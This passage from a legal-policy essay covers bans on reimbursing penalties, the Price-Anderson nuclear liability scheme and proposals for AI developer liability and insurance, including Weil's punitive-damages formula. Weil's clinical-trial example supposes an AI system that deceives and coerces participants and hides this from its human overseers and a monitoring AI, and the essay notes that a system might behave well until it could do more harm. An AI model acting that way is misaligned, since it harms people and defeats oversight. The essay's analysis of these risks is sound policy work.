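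Justice Gageler dissented. Parliament had decided how severe the penalty could be by capping it, making it recoverable as a debt and forbidding imprisonment for failure to pay. He thought a judge had no mandate to make the penalty "more keenly felt". If Myles took the union's money despite an order to pay personally, a court would have to punish him for contempt. A fine for contempt could take the total above the cap, and prison would defeat the purpose of the ban on imprisonment.

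The union added that other Australian statutes, including the Corporations Act, expressly forbid companies to indemnify people against certain penalties, so Parliament could have written such a ban here if it had wanted one. The majority answered that those bans apply in every case, while section 546 lets a judge decide whether a particular offender needs one. Gageler's reading is closer to the text. But he acknowledged the concern that without these orders the deterrent might shrink "ultimately to vanishing point", and he thought it was for Parliament to fix that.

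In *Lamb v Cotogno* (1987) the High Court had said that exemplary damages, the Australian term for punitive damages, can deter even when an insurer pays. The union argued that the same must be true of its officials' penalties. The majority replied that the size of an insured award still shows the court's disapproval, which is one purpose of exemplary damages, but that this has little bearing on civil penalties. Tom Baker defends insured punitive awards in America for much the same reason, which supports them better as condemnation than as deterrence.

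The Federal Court of Australia then set the penalties again in *The Non-Indemnification Personal Payment Case* (2018). It raised the union's to $111,000 and Myles's to $19,500, and ordered Myles not to seek or accept union money for his penalty, before or after he paid it. The regulator had wanted the order to cover money from the union's officers and employees too, but the judges refused, so Myles's colleagues could still give him money to help pay. The judges also refused to make him deliver a cheque to the regulator in person, which they thought "overly officious".

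Enforcing even the narrower order depends on finding out where the money came from. The High Court called this a legitimate concern but expected most people to obey rather than risk punishment for contempt. It noted that a court can make a union produce documents in contempt proceedings, and that officials who help a colleague break the order may be in contempt themselves.

### Did the union change its behaviour?

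The regulator was soon seeking personal payment orders in 14 other cases, according to AREEA, an employers' group. Master Builders Victoria reported that Myles received a second order, for $44,000, within four months. It concerned his conduct in 2013 and 2014, before the first order, so it doesn't show that the first order failed to deter him. In a later case over a picket in New South Wales, a court ordered an official to pay $65,000 of a $100,000 penalty personally. The Master Builders Association of NSW described this as the highest such amount the regulator had obtained by then.

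The union kept breaking the law. In September 2018, a month after the Federal Court settled the final wording of Myles's order, a delegate named Kevin Pattinson told two solar panel installers that they had to join a union before they could work on a site near Melbourne. The union had long followed this "no ticket, no start" policy, although it had been unlawful since at least the 1990s. A trial judge imposed penalties of $63,000 on the union and $6,000 on Pattinson. An appeal court reduced them to $40,000 and $4,500 because it thought penalties near the maximum should be kept for the worst misconduct.

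In *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Pattinson* (2022), the High Court of Australia restored the original penalties. Six of the seven judges held that the purpose of a civil penalty under the Act is "primarily, if not solely" deterrence, and that retribution has no part in it. A court may therefore impose the maximum for a fairly minor violation if nothing less is likely to prevent another, but it may not go beyond what deterrence reasonably requires. The union had committed about 150 violations since around 2000, and the judges concluded from this that it regarded penalties as an "acceptable cost of doing business".

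This approach is closer to Polinsky and Shavell's theory than to American punitive damages. But the Australian judges wanted the union to obey the law, so they compared the penalty with what the union gained rather than with the harm it caused. They could not exceed the statutory maximum, however rich the union was.

Violations continued after 2018. According to the national workplace regulator's *CFMEU and officials penalised for unlawful conduct* (2024), a union official threatened in July 2020 to have subcontractors' employees refuse to work at a Brisbane school site. The regulator, the Fair Work Ombudsman, also won penalties against the union and three officials over their conduct at an Adelaide prison site in 2021.

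Personal payment orders may still have prevented some violations. The fairest test would compare officials who expected to pay personally with similar officials who didn't, but nobody appears to have done this. The orders were not enough to change the organisation, however. In August 2024, after allegations of corruption and links to organised crime, the government put the union's construction arm under an outside administrator. According to its New South Wales branch, 270 officials lost their jobs (The New Daily, 2024). Violations may have continued even after that. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *FWO alleges CFMEU officials unlawfully entered and remained on site exclusion zone* (2026) describes an undecided court case about two organisers' alleged conduct in November 2024.

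### Other bans on reimbursement

Several other laws and regulators try to stop people from passing on a penalty. They differ mainly in whom they bind.

| Rule | Who may not pay | What they may not pay | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Myles | The union, because he may not accept its money | His civil penalty | Union records, contempt proceedings |
| US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act | The company he or she acted for | An individual's fine for bribing foreign officials | Company accounts and audits |
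| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlements | Anyone, including an insurer | The civil penalty in the settlement | Company filings, insurance claims, tax returns |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules | Employers and insurers that the FCA regulates | An FCA penalty | Supervision of both |
| New Zealand workplace safety law | Anyone | A fine under that law | Policy documents, accident investigations |
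| New South Wales workplace safety law | Anyone without a reasonable excuse | A monetary penalty under that law | Policy documents, accident investigations |

Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an individual's fine "may not be paid, directly or indirectly," by the company. The ban doesn't mention insurers or friends. But the Act also requires companies listed in America to keep accurate accounts, so a company that disguised a reimbursement as a consulting fee would break that rule too, and its auditors might notice.

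The SEC's standard settlement terms have long been broader. A person who settles promises not to seek or accept "reimbursement or indemnification from any source", including insurance, and not to deduct the penalty from taxable income. These terms do not automatically bind someone who fights the case and loses. They also do not ensure that the penalty is a burden to the person who pays it. Elon Musk replied "Worth it" when someone asked him about the cost a few weeks after he paid the SEC $20 million in 2018 over his tweets about taking Tesla private.

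The FCA bars firms from paying their employees' penalties, and a separate rule covers insurance. No firm may "enter into, arrange, claim on or make a payment under" a policy that covers an FCA penalty, although it may insure the legal costs of fighting one. British insurers are also regulated firms, so the FCA can inspect the seller's records as well as the buyer's. An insurer in Bermuda may be outside the rule, but a British bank still can't buy its policy or claim on it.

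New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 makes insurance against its fines "of no effect". Giving or receiving an indemnity for those fines is also an offence, punishable by a fine of up to NZ$50,000 for an individual and NZ$250,000 for a company. Businesses may still insure against having to pay reparation to victims. New South Wales created a similar offence in 2020, covering insurance and other arrangements for "liability for a monetary penalty".

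These two laws are stricter than California's rule in *PPG*, which an insurer willing to pay can ignore. An insurer that pays a New Zealand safety fine commits an offence. Bans on insurance are also easier to enforce than bans on employer reimbursement, because an insurer has to offer its policies to many customers and put the terms in writing, while an employer and an executive can make their agreement in private.

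### What Delaware lets a company pay

American companies usually have much more freedom to protect their leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law lets a company cover the legal costs, judgments, fines and settlements of directors, officers and employees when outsiders sue them over their work. The person must have "acted in good faith" and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's best interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. When somebody sues on the company's behalf, the company can generally cover only legal expenses.

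Delaware's good faith test concerns loyalty to the company, not the safety of strangers. Suppose the victims in the worm case also win punitive damages from the executive who approved the release. The executive knew about the danger but believed releasing the model early would help the developer beat a rival. If the release broke no law, the executive might pass the test even though a jury had found conscious disregard for other people's safety. An executive who knowingly broke a safety statute should fail, because Delaware courts treat deliberate lawbreaking as bad faith even when the company profits.

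Directors who were not involved in the case usually make the decision for a serving director or officer, or choose a lawyer to make it. Losing the lawsuit does not by itself prove bad faith, so colleagues have a lot of discretion to be generous.

*Waltuch v. Conticommodity* (1996) shows both the good-faith limit on indemnity and a way around it. Norton Waltuch, a silver trader, wanted his former employer to pay his legal bills after investors and a federal regulator accused him of market manipulation. A federal appeals court held that the company's articles could not entitle him to indemnity if he had acted in bad faith. But Delaware law requires a company to pay the legal expenses of a director or officer who defends a case successfully. The court counted Waltuch's defense against the investors as successful because he had paid them nothing, even though they had dropped their claims because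 his employer paid more than $35 million to settle.

Delaware also lets a company buy insurance for its leaders against liabilities that the company could not cover itself, though California's public policy bar might still stop an insurer from paying the punitive part. For less senior staff, California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer by following orders, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed the orders were unlawful. A legislature that wanted AI executives to pay personally would have to expressly override these rules.

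### Would personal penalties work at an AI developer?

Suppose a new law lets a court impose a $2 million penalty on an executive who releases a model without required safety tests, and bars the developer from reimbursing the executive. The executive thinks skipping the tests carries a 10% chance of a penalty and running them a 5% chance. Running the tests therefore saves the executive an expected $100,000. If the developer reimbursed the penalty, the tests would save the executive nothing.

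But many executives at AI companies own shares. If skipping the tests means an earlier release that adds $500,000 to the value of this executive's shares, the penalty is too small. Myles had no such financial stake in the concrete. A personal penalty for an AI executive would have to be based on what the executive stood to gain, and a fixed maximum like the one in the Fair Work Act could easily be too low.

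The developer could also repay the executive later through a bonus. At a tax rate of 50%, a $4 million bonus would cover the $2 million penalty, and Anthropic takes in that much in about half an hour. An order like Myles's would forbid the bonus if it was connected to the penalty, but the company could say it was rewarding a good year. A court could make this harder by requiring the developer to disclose the executive's pay for several years and the directors to certify that none of it was reimbursement. A director who signed a false certificate would also be at personal risk.

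A higher salary agreed in advance is less of a problem, because only a payment that depends on the penalty removes the reason to be careful. If the developer pays the executive an extra $200,000 a year for taking a job with this risk, the executive keeps the money whether or not a penalty follows, so running the tests still saves an expected $100,000.

Such an order is harder to write against the developer itself. Myles's order had to cover only one likely payer. A developer might get money from an ordinary insurer, an offshore insurer, a parent company, an investor or a customer that had signed an indemnity, and any that the order left out could pay. This problem arose even with individual CFMEU officials, because the union's Queensland arm also had a separate state union. The state union's executive passed resolutions based on legal advice that apparently relied on the courts having named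 only the federal union.

An order that used the SEC's phrase "from any source" would not need to list the sources. But taken literally, the phrase would forbid a company to pay at all, because a company's money comes from its customers, investors and lenders. The ban would have to be limited to payments that somebody makes because of the penalty. It would then stop an insurance claim or an indemnity but not an ordinary price rise. No order can stop the loss from reaching the shareholders, including employees who own stock and had nothing to do with the release.

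A personal penalty avoids that problem, but only if the court can identify the right person. Myles was easy to identify because he stood at the gate and told the police what he was doing. At a large AI developer, researchers, testers, lawyers and executives may all contribute to a release, and each may honestly believe that somebody else checked the dangerous part. Polinsky and Shavell raised the same difficulty about Philip Morris.

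British bank regulators deal with this problem by making banks record in advance what each senior manager is responsible for. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure a supplier was ready. A law on AI could require a developer to name the person who approves each release. Developers could get around this by naming somebody junior who has no power to refuse, so the law would also have to require that the named person can stop the release.

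Personal penalties could also make people hide problems. If liability depends on what an executive knew, the executive has a reason not to ask, and an engineer may hesitate to write down a failed test that could cost the boss $2 million. Companies already have some reasons to hide problems, but those reasons are stronger when somebody's own savings are at stake. A legislature could weaken them by penalising the failure to run and report a required test, whatever the executive knew about the result.

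It could also reward candour. The judges in *Pattinson* thought a modest penalty might be enough where a wrongdoer showed real remorse or the union had disciplined the official responsible. American aviation regulators go further and generally impose no fine or suspension on a pilot who reports an accidental violation to a confidential safety programme within ten days. Similar protection could cover an engineer who reports a failed test, but not an executive who reads the report and releases the model anyway.

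## The Price-Anderson Act: public indemnity in exchange for no punitive damages

When a government promises to cover a company's liabilities, taxpayers could end up paying the company's punitive damages. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build reactors feared that lawsuits over one accident would bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the industry could owe for an accident and set up a fund for victims. In 1988 Congress added a ban on punitive damages against anyone whose liability the federal government has to cover. Cristian Trout has used the Act as a model for AI.

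### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The owner of a commercial nuclear power plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A single pool of insurers sells all of this insurance, and the Commission puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million.

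If claims exceed the $500 million of private insurance, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 95 reactors in the scheme, so the second layer could raise about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge would add roughly $750 million. With the private insurance, the total is about $16.3 billion for one accident, and courts can't make the industry pay more.

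For damages above that ceiling, victims depend on Congress, which has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary and could tax the industry to pay for it. Critics of the Act point out that estimates of the cost of the Fukushima disaster reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

The government's share used to be much larger. In 1957 operators needed $60 million of private coverage, and the government promised to cover the next $500 million. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, that amount falls by a dollar for every dollar of required private coverage above $60 million, so the government no longer indemnifies large power reactors, though it still indemnifies small reactors and university reactors.

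The government also indemnifies the companies and universities that run nuclear weapons plants and laboratories for the Department of Energy, and they need no insurance for nuclear accidents. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) gives the limit of this indemnity as about $13.7 billion per accident after a 2018 adjustment for inflation. The indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also protects outsiders who are liable for an accident. The standard example when Congress debated the Act was an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor.

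In return, the operator gives up most of its defences if an accident does substantial damage outside the plant, so victims don't have to prove that anybody was at fault. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

### Karen Silkwood's plutonium

The 1957 Act did not mention punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a jury could award punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company that federal regulators had not fined.

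Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. On three days in November 1974, monitors found plutonium on her or in her samples. It had also spread through her apartment, and many of her belongings had to be destroyed. She died less than a week later in a car crash that the courts treated as unrelated. Nobody established how the plutonium had left the plant. The jury rejected Kerr-McGee's claim that she had taken it to embarrass the company, and awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

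Federal investigators had found only one violation in the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. Kerr-McGee argued that Congress had left nuclear safety entirely to federal regulators, and that punitive damages under state law amounted to safety regulation. The Court had held a year earlier that states may not regulate nuclear safety.

Justice Byron White replied for the majority that Congress had assumed throughout its debates on Price-Anderson that ordinary state tort law would still apply. Punitive damages had long been part of that law, so the company had to show that Congress meant to remove them, and it could not. White admitted a "tension" between exclusive federal regulation and state damages, but thought Congress had chosen to tolerate it.

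Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, would have allowed only compensation. A company that owes compensation can keep following the federal rules and pay for any injuries that result. Punitive damages are meant to make it change its practices, and a company that changed nothing could expect larger and larger awards until it met the jury's standard instead of the regulator's. The $10 million punitive award was also 100 times the maximum federal penalty for a single violation. The distinction is less sharp than Blackmun suggested, because compensation also gives companies a financial reason to be careful. But he was right that the jury was second-guessing experts who had reviewed the same events and found no reason to impose a fine.

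Price-Anderson did not cover Kerr-McGee's plant, so the company would have had to pay the $10 million itself. The case went back to the lower courts, and in 1986 the company settled for $1.38 million.

### Why the ban covers only some operators

Blackmun also considered plants that the Act did cover. Once an accident used up the private insurance, the government would have to pay the punitive damages, which would compensate nobody and would not deter the operator. The majority's reading, he wrote, put the government "in the absurd position of paying them". If claims exceeded the ceiling, some victims would collect far more than they had lost and others less. Much the same could happen to the creditors of a bankrupt developer if punitive claims ranked equally with the rest.

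Congress considered two solutions. One, proposed by a House subcommittee, would have let juries keep awarding punitive damages but forbidden paying them from the insurance or the indemnity. Wrongdoers would have had to pay the damages themselves, but operators and contractors would also have faced unlimited liability, which the Act was supposed to prevent. The full committee dropped the idea.

The 1988 law instead bans the award of punitive damages itself, in section 2210(s) of the code. The ban covers any defendant in a nuclear accident case for whom the United States must pay under an indemnity agreement. A Senate committee explained that federal taxpayers should not have to pay punitive damages, just as they don't when somebody sues the government directly.

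| Operator | Who pays the victims | Can a court award punitive damages? |
|---|---|---|
| Large power reactor | Its insurers, then the owners of all large reactors | Yes, unless federal money would be needed |
| Small power reactor | Its insurers, then the government, up to $500 million | Not if the government has to pay |
| Nonprofit university reactor | The university for the first $250,000, then the government, up to $500 million | Not if the government has to pay |
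| Energy Department contractor | The government | No |

The owners of large commercial reactors are therefore the operators most exposed to punitive damages, but they may not be exposed for the largest accidents. Another Senate committee said that the ban also protects them if a punitive award would push the total past the two private layers, because the government would then have to pay the excess. On that reading, a reckless owner could face punitive damages for a $300 million accident but not for a $30 billion one.

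The Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1995) concerns the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. More than 2,000 people sued, alleging that the plant's operators had ignored warnings about faulty equipment and falsified leak tests. A federal appeals court held that the plaintiffs could seek punitive damages because the accident happened before the ban. The operators objected that the shared layer would spread any large award across the whole industry.

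The court accepted that this would happen and noted that Pennsylvania lets an insurer pay punitive damages for someone who is only vicariously liable. That describes the owners of the other reactors fairly well, but not the operator that falsified its tests. Suppose compensation uses up the $500 million of insurance and a jury adds $200 million in punitive damages. Owners would owe about $2.1 million for each of the 95 reactors, so the owner of the one that failed would pay about 1% of the punitive damages.

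The court let the trial judge put compensation first and refuse punitive damages if there wasn't enough money for both. The issue never arose, because the claims later failed for lack of evidence that the plaintiffs had received enough radiation to make them ill. In 2002, testimony to the U.S. Senate still described commercial operators' liability for reckless misconduct as something that might need clarifying.

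### What deters a contractor that can't be punished in court?

The same 1988 law also let the Energy Department fine its contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules. The maximum was originally $100,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, and has since risen with inflation. The contractors pay these fines themselves, so the cost doesn't fall on the government.

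At first the law exempted seven named institutions from penalties and automatically cancelled the penalties of nonprofit educational institutions. Congress ended those exemptions in 2005, but it limited a nonprofit's penalties to the fees it earns under its contract in a year. If a university earns $5 million in fees in a year for running a laboratory, its penalties can't exceed $5 million, however much damage it does.

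These sums are small compared with the harm. In 2019, a subcontractor accidentally broke open a sealed radioactive source at the University of Washington. The incident displaced more than 200 researchers and staff and cost about $150 million. A penalty that large would require 1,500 separate violations at the original maximum.

The department can do more through its contracts. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. The department cut the laboratory operator's fee for that year by about 90%, or $57 million, and later put the contract out to bid. A contractor that depends on government work has good reason to fear losing its fee or its contract. But it can lose only what it earns from the government, and that is less when its contract is close to ending.

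Taxpayers came close to paying a large punitive award for conduct that predated the 1988 ban. Landowners near the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado sued two contractors, Dow and Rockwell, over plutonium that had escaped from the plant. In 2006 a jury included about $200 million in punitive damages in its verdict. An appeals court threw the verdict out, and the parties eventually settled for $375 million, which the government covered. Rockwell did have to pay an $18.5 million criminal fine itself in 1992 for environmental crimes at the plant.

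The Department of Energy says its enforcement office has a "proven track record", and argues that the indemnity makes its sites safer because good contractors would refuse the work without it. Both claims are plausible, but the department hires the contractors, sets their deadlines and evaluates its own enforcement. Serious accidents are also too rare to show whether contractors would have been more careful if juries could still award punitive damages against them.

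### A cap and compulsory insurance for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would apply the nuclear model to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the type of failure, or the target, such as a power grid. The developer would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Its liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could claim only from the developer, not its customers. This liability would be capped, with compulsory insurance to pay the claims.

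Trout argues that a liability cap is less of a concession to developers than it appears, because a company already can't lose more than it owns. If the law set the cap at $200 billion and required the company to insure up to it, the company would pay for much more of the risk through its premiums. Trout thinks a cap much higher than that would add little safety and would mainly lead developers to build less.

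Compulsory insurance also helps with overconfidence. The developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, but before they release anything, they must pay a premium based on an insurer's estimate of it.

Insurance for a similar AI scheme would be hard to find. After almost 70 years, private insurers offer a nuclear site only $500 million, and the rest of the nuclear fund comes from 95 reactors contributing $158 million each. If there were five frontier developers, the same contribution would raise $790 million. To reach $200 billion, each would have to promise $40 billion. Anthropic might manage that once, but smaller rivals could not, and a pool in which one member's failure ruins the others would not pay victims reliably.

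One advantage of sharing the bill is that it gives companies a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Trout describes how the institute once got a utility's chief executive removed by showing the company's board and the federal regulator the warnings he had ignored. Five AI developers that each stood to lose $40 billion over a rival's mistake would probably want to see that rival's safety tests, though antitrust law and trade secrets would make that harder.

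Trout does not say whether juries could still award punitive damages within the cap. Such awards would raise the problem Congress faced in 1988. If insurers and rival developers paid the award, it would punish the wrong companies, and if the developer had to pay it on top of the cap, its liability would no longer be limited.

### A government indemnity priced by survey

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure AI disasters that could be too large for any private insurer. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run. Trout reasons that a government can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so it is already insuring developers for free and might as well charge them.

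He prefers this to using punitive damages against catastrophic risk, partly because he thinks a fee would make it clearer to developers what to fix. The fee would also work for a disaster that left nobody able to pay, since developers would pay it beforehand. The indemnity would be worthless in such a disaster, so the fee would function as a tax on the risk.

Nuclear operators also pay for their indemnities, but the fee is crude because it depends only on the reactor's capacity. The statute sets it at $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat output, or $90,000 for a reactor with a capacity of three million kilowatts. A careful operator therefore pays as much as a careless one with a reactor of the same size.

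Trout wants the fee to follow the risk. In its simplest form, the fee for a training run would be

fee = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …,

where each *L* is the cost of one type of disaster and each *p* is the chance that the model causes it. A government agency would estimate the costs. The chances would come from a regular survey of independent experts and of the developers themselves, who know most about their models. If the survey put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at one in 5,000, that disaster would add $20 million to the fee.

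Nobody can wait for a disaster to find out which experts were right, so Trout would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's score is

log(actual share of experts who gave it ÷ average predicted share),

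using a geometric average.

Suppose experts are asked whether the chance of a disaster is above or below one in 1,000. Every expert predicts that 25% will say "above", but 40% do. With natural logarithms, "above" scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47, and "below" scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −0.22. This scoring encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes "above" will expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so expects to earn the most by giving it.

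An expert does best by answering honestly only if they expect most of the others to be honest and have no other reason to lie. Developers do have a reason to lie, because a low estimate reduces their fees. Trout suggests making the payments for good answers much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, each developer could still affect its rivals' fees, which would make it hard for them all to agree to play down the danger but would tempt each of them to exaggerate it. Trout would therefore fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and have independent experts heavily outnumber the developers. He would also stop participants from polling the experts shortly before the official survey, since the method fails if people already know how others will answer.

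A deeper weakness is that the scoring rewards answers for being surprisingly popular rather than true, and experts who share a mistaken theory could all report it honestly. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The few existing studies support it, but they asked consumers or students about things they know, which is much easier than asking anyone about a disaster that has never happened.

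The survey questions matter as much as the scoring. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depends only on that, two developers training models of the same size will pay the same, as two reactor owners do. Suppose five developers each face a $20 million fee, and one of them could halve its own risk with $6 million of tests. It would run the tests if its fee reflected its own risk, because they would cut the fee by $10 million, but it would skip them if the fee reflected the average risk of all five, because the cut would be only $2 million. The survey would therefore have to cover each developer's safeguards, and the experts would have to see them.

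A developer pays when it trains a model, but it may take its worst risks later, by removing a safeguard or ignoring reports of misuse. The government could charge again at release or whenever the developer made a major change. It could also copy the nuclear programme by fining indemnified developers that break safety rules.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions under a formula called quadratic financing, which favours projects with many backers. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. Developers could abuse this by splitting one contribution among several shell companies, so the programme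 would need to check who was paying.

### Shielding developers without a fund

Price-Anderson limits lawsuits but guarantees victims a source of money. Several recent American proposals would limit lawsuits against AI developers without doing that.

Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

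Suppose a criminal used a model to write a worm that did $2 billion of damage. If the developer's tests had been careless but honest, the victims could not have recovered anything from the developer. If they could prove recklessness, they could have claimed all their losses and probably punitive damages too. This is the opposite of the nuclear bargain, which gives up punishment to make compensation certain. It also makes it even riskier for a developer to write a candid memo about a model's dangers, since the company could owe billions or nothing depending on that memo.

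Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (2025) would shield an AI developer from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its system and a client is harmed. The developer would have to publish technical information about the system. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, so punitive claims for recklessness would survive. Because the professional would still be liable, the bill would move the cost of a developer's ordinary mistakes to its customers without an indemnity clause.

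In March 2026 the White House published a framework of recommendations for a national AI law. It asked Congress to override state laws that regulate how companies develop AI, while leaving states free to enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection. Ordinary negligence law is also general, so most injury suits would probably continue. But the framework said that states should not be able to penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. A court might decide that this rules out punitive damages, because they are meant to punish, but still allows compensation. The victims of the worm could then recover their losses but could not have the developer punished for ignoring the danger. The framework proposed no fund in exchange and no federal penalty to replace the state one.

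Small differences in the wording of a federal AI law could decide how much of state tort law survives. In *Silkwood*, the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not displace punitive damages, because Congress had not said it should. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain approved medical devices also blocked ordinary injury suits, because a duty to pay damages is a kind of requirement. An AI law with similar wording could end claims for compensation as well as punishment, even if its sponsors talked only about state regulators. Congress could avoid that by stating which claims survive and whether they include punitive damages.

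## Gabriel Weil's proposal: punitive damages for disasters no one could pay for

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and insurance, and releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can pay at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million. Suppose also that $50 million of tests would halve the risk. The tests would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but the developer would skip them because they would save it only about $5 million.

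In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed using punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability that an AI developer would escape in a catastrophe. When a smaller accident reveals the same danger, the developer would pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it did. This is nearly the opposite of the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the nuclear industry owes for a disaster and often rules out punitive damages.

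### Which disasters count

A lawsuit is useless if a disaster kills everyone or destroys the courts, and nearly useless if the damages far exceed what the developer and its insurers can pay. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

Van der Merwe and colleagues make the same point about harms larger than a company's capitalisation. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. They would rely mainly on regulation for such risks and use tort law to fill the gaps. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that courts or legislatures could adapt tort law to cover these risks.

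In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favoured "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Weil objected that this can't deter the worst catastrophes, including the human extinction that Anthropic's chief executive had publicly warned about.

Weil would base punitive damages on the risk of harms larger than insurance could cover. He told AXRP that the largest policies were around $10 billion, although his article assumes a limit of $1 trillion. Trout estimates that insurers could feasibly cover about $20 billion. Weil would start with a low limit and let developers prove that they can insure more. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, it would owe ordinary compensation for disasters up to that size, and only the risk of larger ones would count towards punitive damages.

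### The clinical trial

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue.

Nobody wanted the system to lie. The problem showed up in a fairly small way, perhaps because the system's only goal was to finish the trial, but the people who deployed it couldn't have been confident of that beforehand. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

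Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so Weil would give each participant $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation. He would not award punitive damages for an ordinary malfunction unconnected to a larger danger.

### The calculation

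Weil published his formula in a blog post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*).

The figures in this table are invented. They assume that a developer should expect five related accidents, each of which injures one plaintiff.

| Term | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Expected uninsurable harm from the decision to train or deploy the system | $500 million |
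| *CP* | This plaintiff's compensation | $20 million |
| *CT* | Total payable harm expected from the same decision | $100 million |
| *EP* | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury | 1 |
| *EA* | Average elasticity across all the payable harm | 1 |
| *S* | This plaintiff's punitive damages | $100 million |

The plaintiff suffered a fifth of the payable harm, so the plaintiff receives a fifth of the $500 million. The punitive damages are five times the compensation.

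Elasticity measures how much precautions against the small accident would also reduce the large risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If the same precautions reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Suppose one of the five accidents has an elasticity of 1 and the other four have an elasticity of 0.25, for an average of 0.4. The first plaintiff would receive $250 million and the others $62.5 million each. The total is still $500 million, but the developer now gains the most by preventing the accident most closely tied to the catastrophe.

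Weil isn't quite consistent about *CT*. He defines it as expected harm, but suggests that a jury could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done, which can be very different. If the clinical trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong, a $2 billion award would cost the deployer $200 million in expectation, a tenth of the risk it created. The award would have to be $20 billion for the deployer to face the full $2 billion. The version based on expected harm gives the right incentive, but a jury would have to estimate the likelihood of the accident as well as that of the catastrophe.

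### What the Constitution would allow

When all the accidents have the same elasticity, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is *N* ÷ *CT*. It rises when the accidents are smaller or rarer, or when the catastrophic risk is larger. These figures are also invented.

| Case | Expected uninsurable harm | Accidents expected | Compensation for each | Punitive damages for each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
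| Original example | $500 million | 5 | $20 million | $100 million | 5:1 |
| Smaller accidents | $500 million | 5 | $2 million | $100 million | 50:1 |
| Larger catastrophic risk | $5 billion | 5 | $20 million | $1 billion | 50:1 |
| Rarer accidents | $500 million | 1 | $20 million | $500 million | 25:1 |
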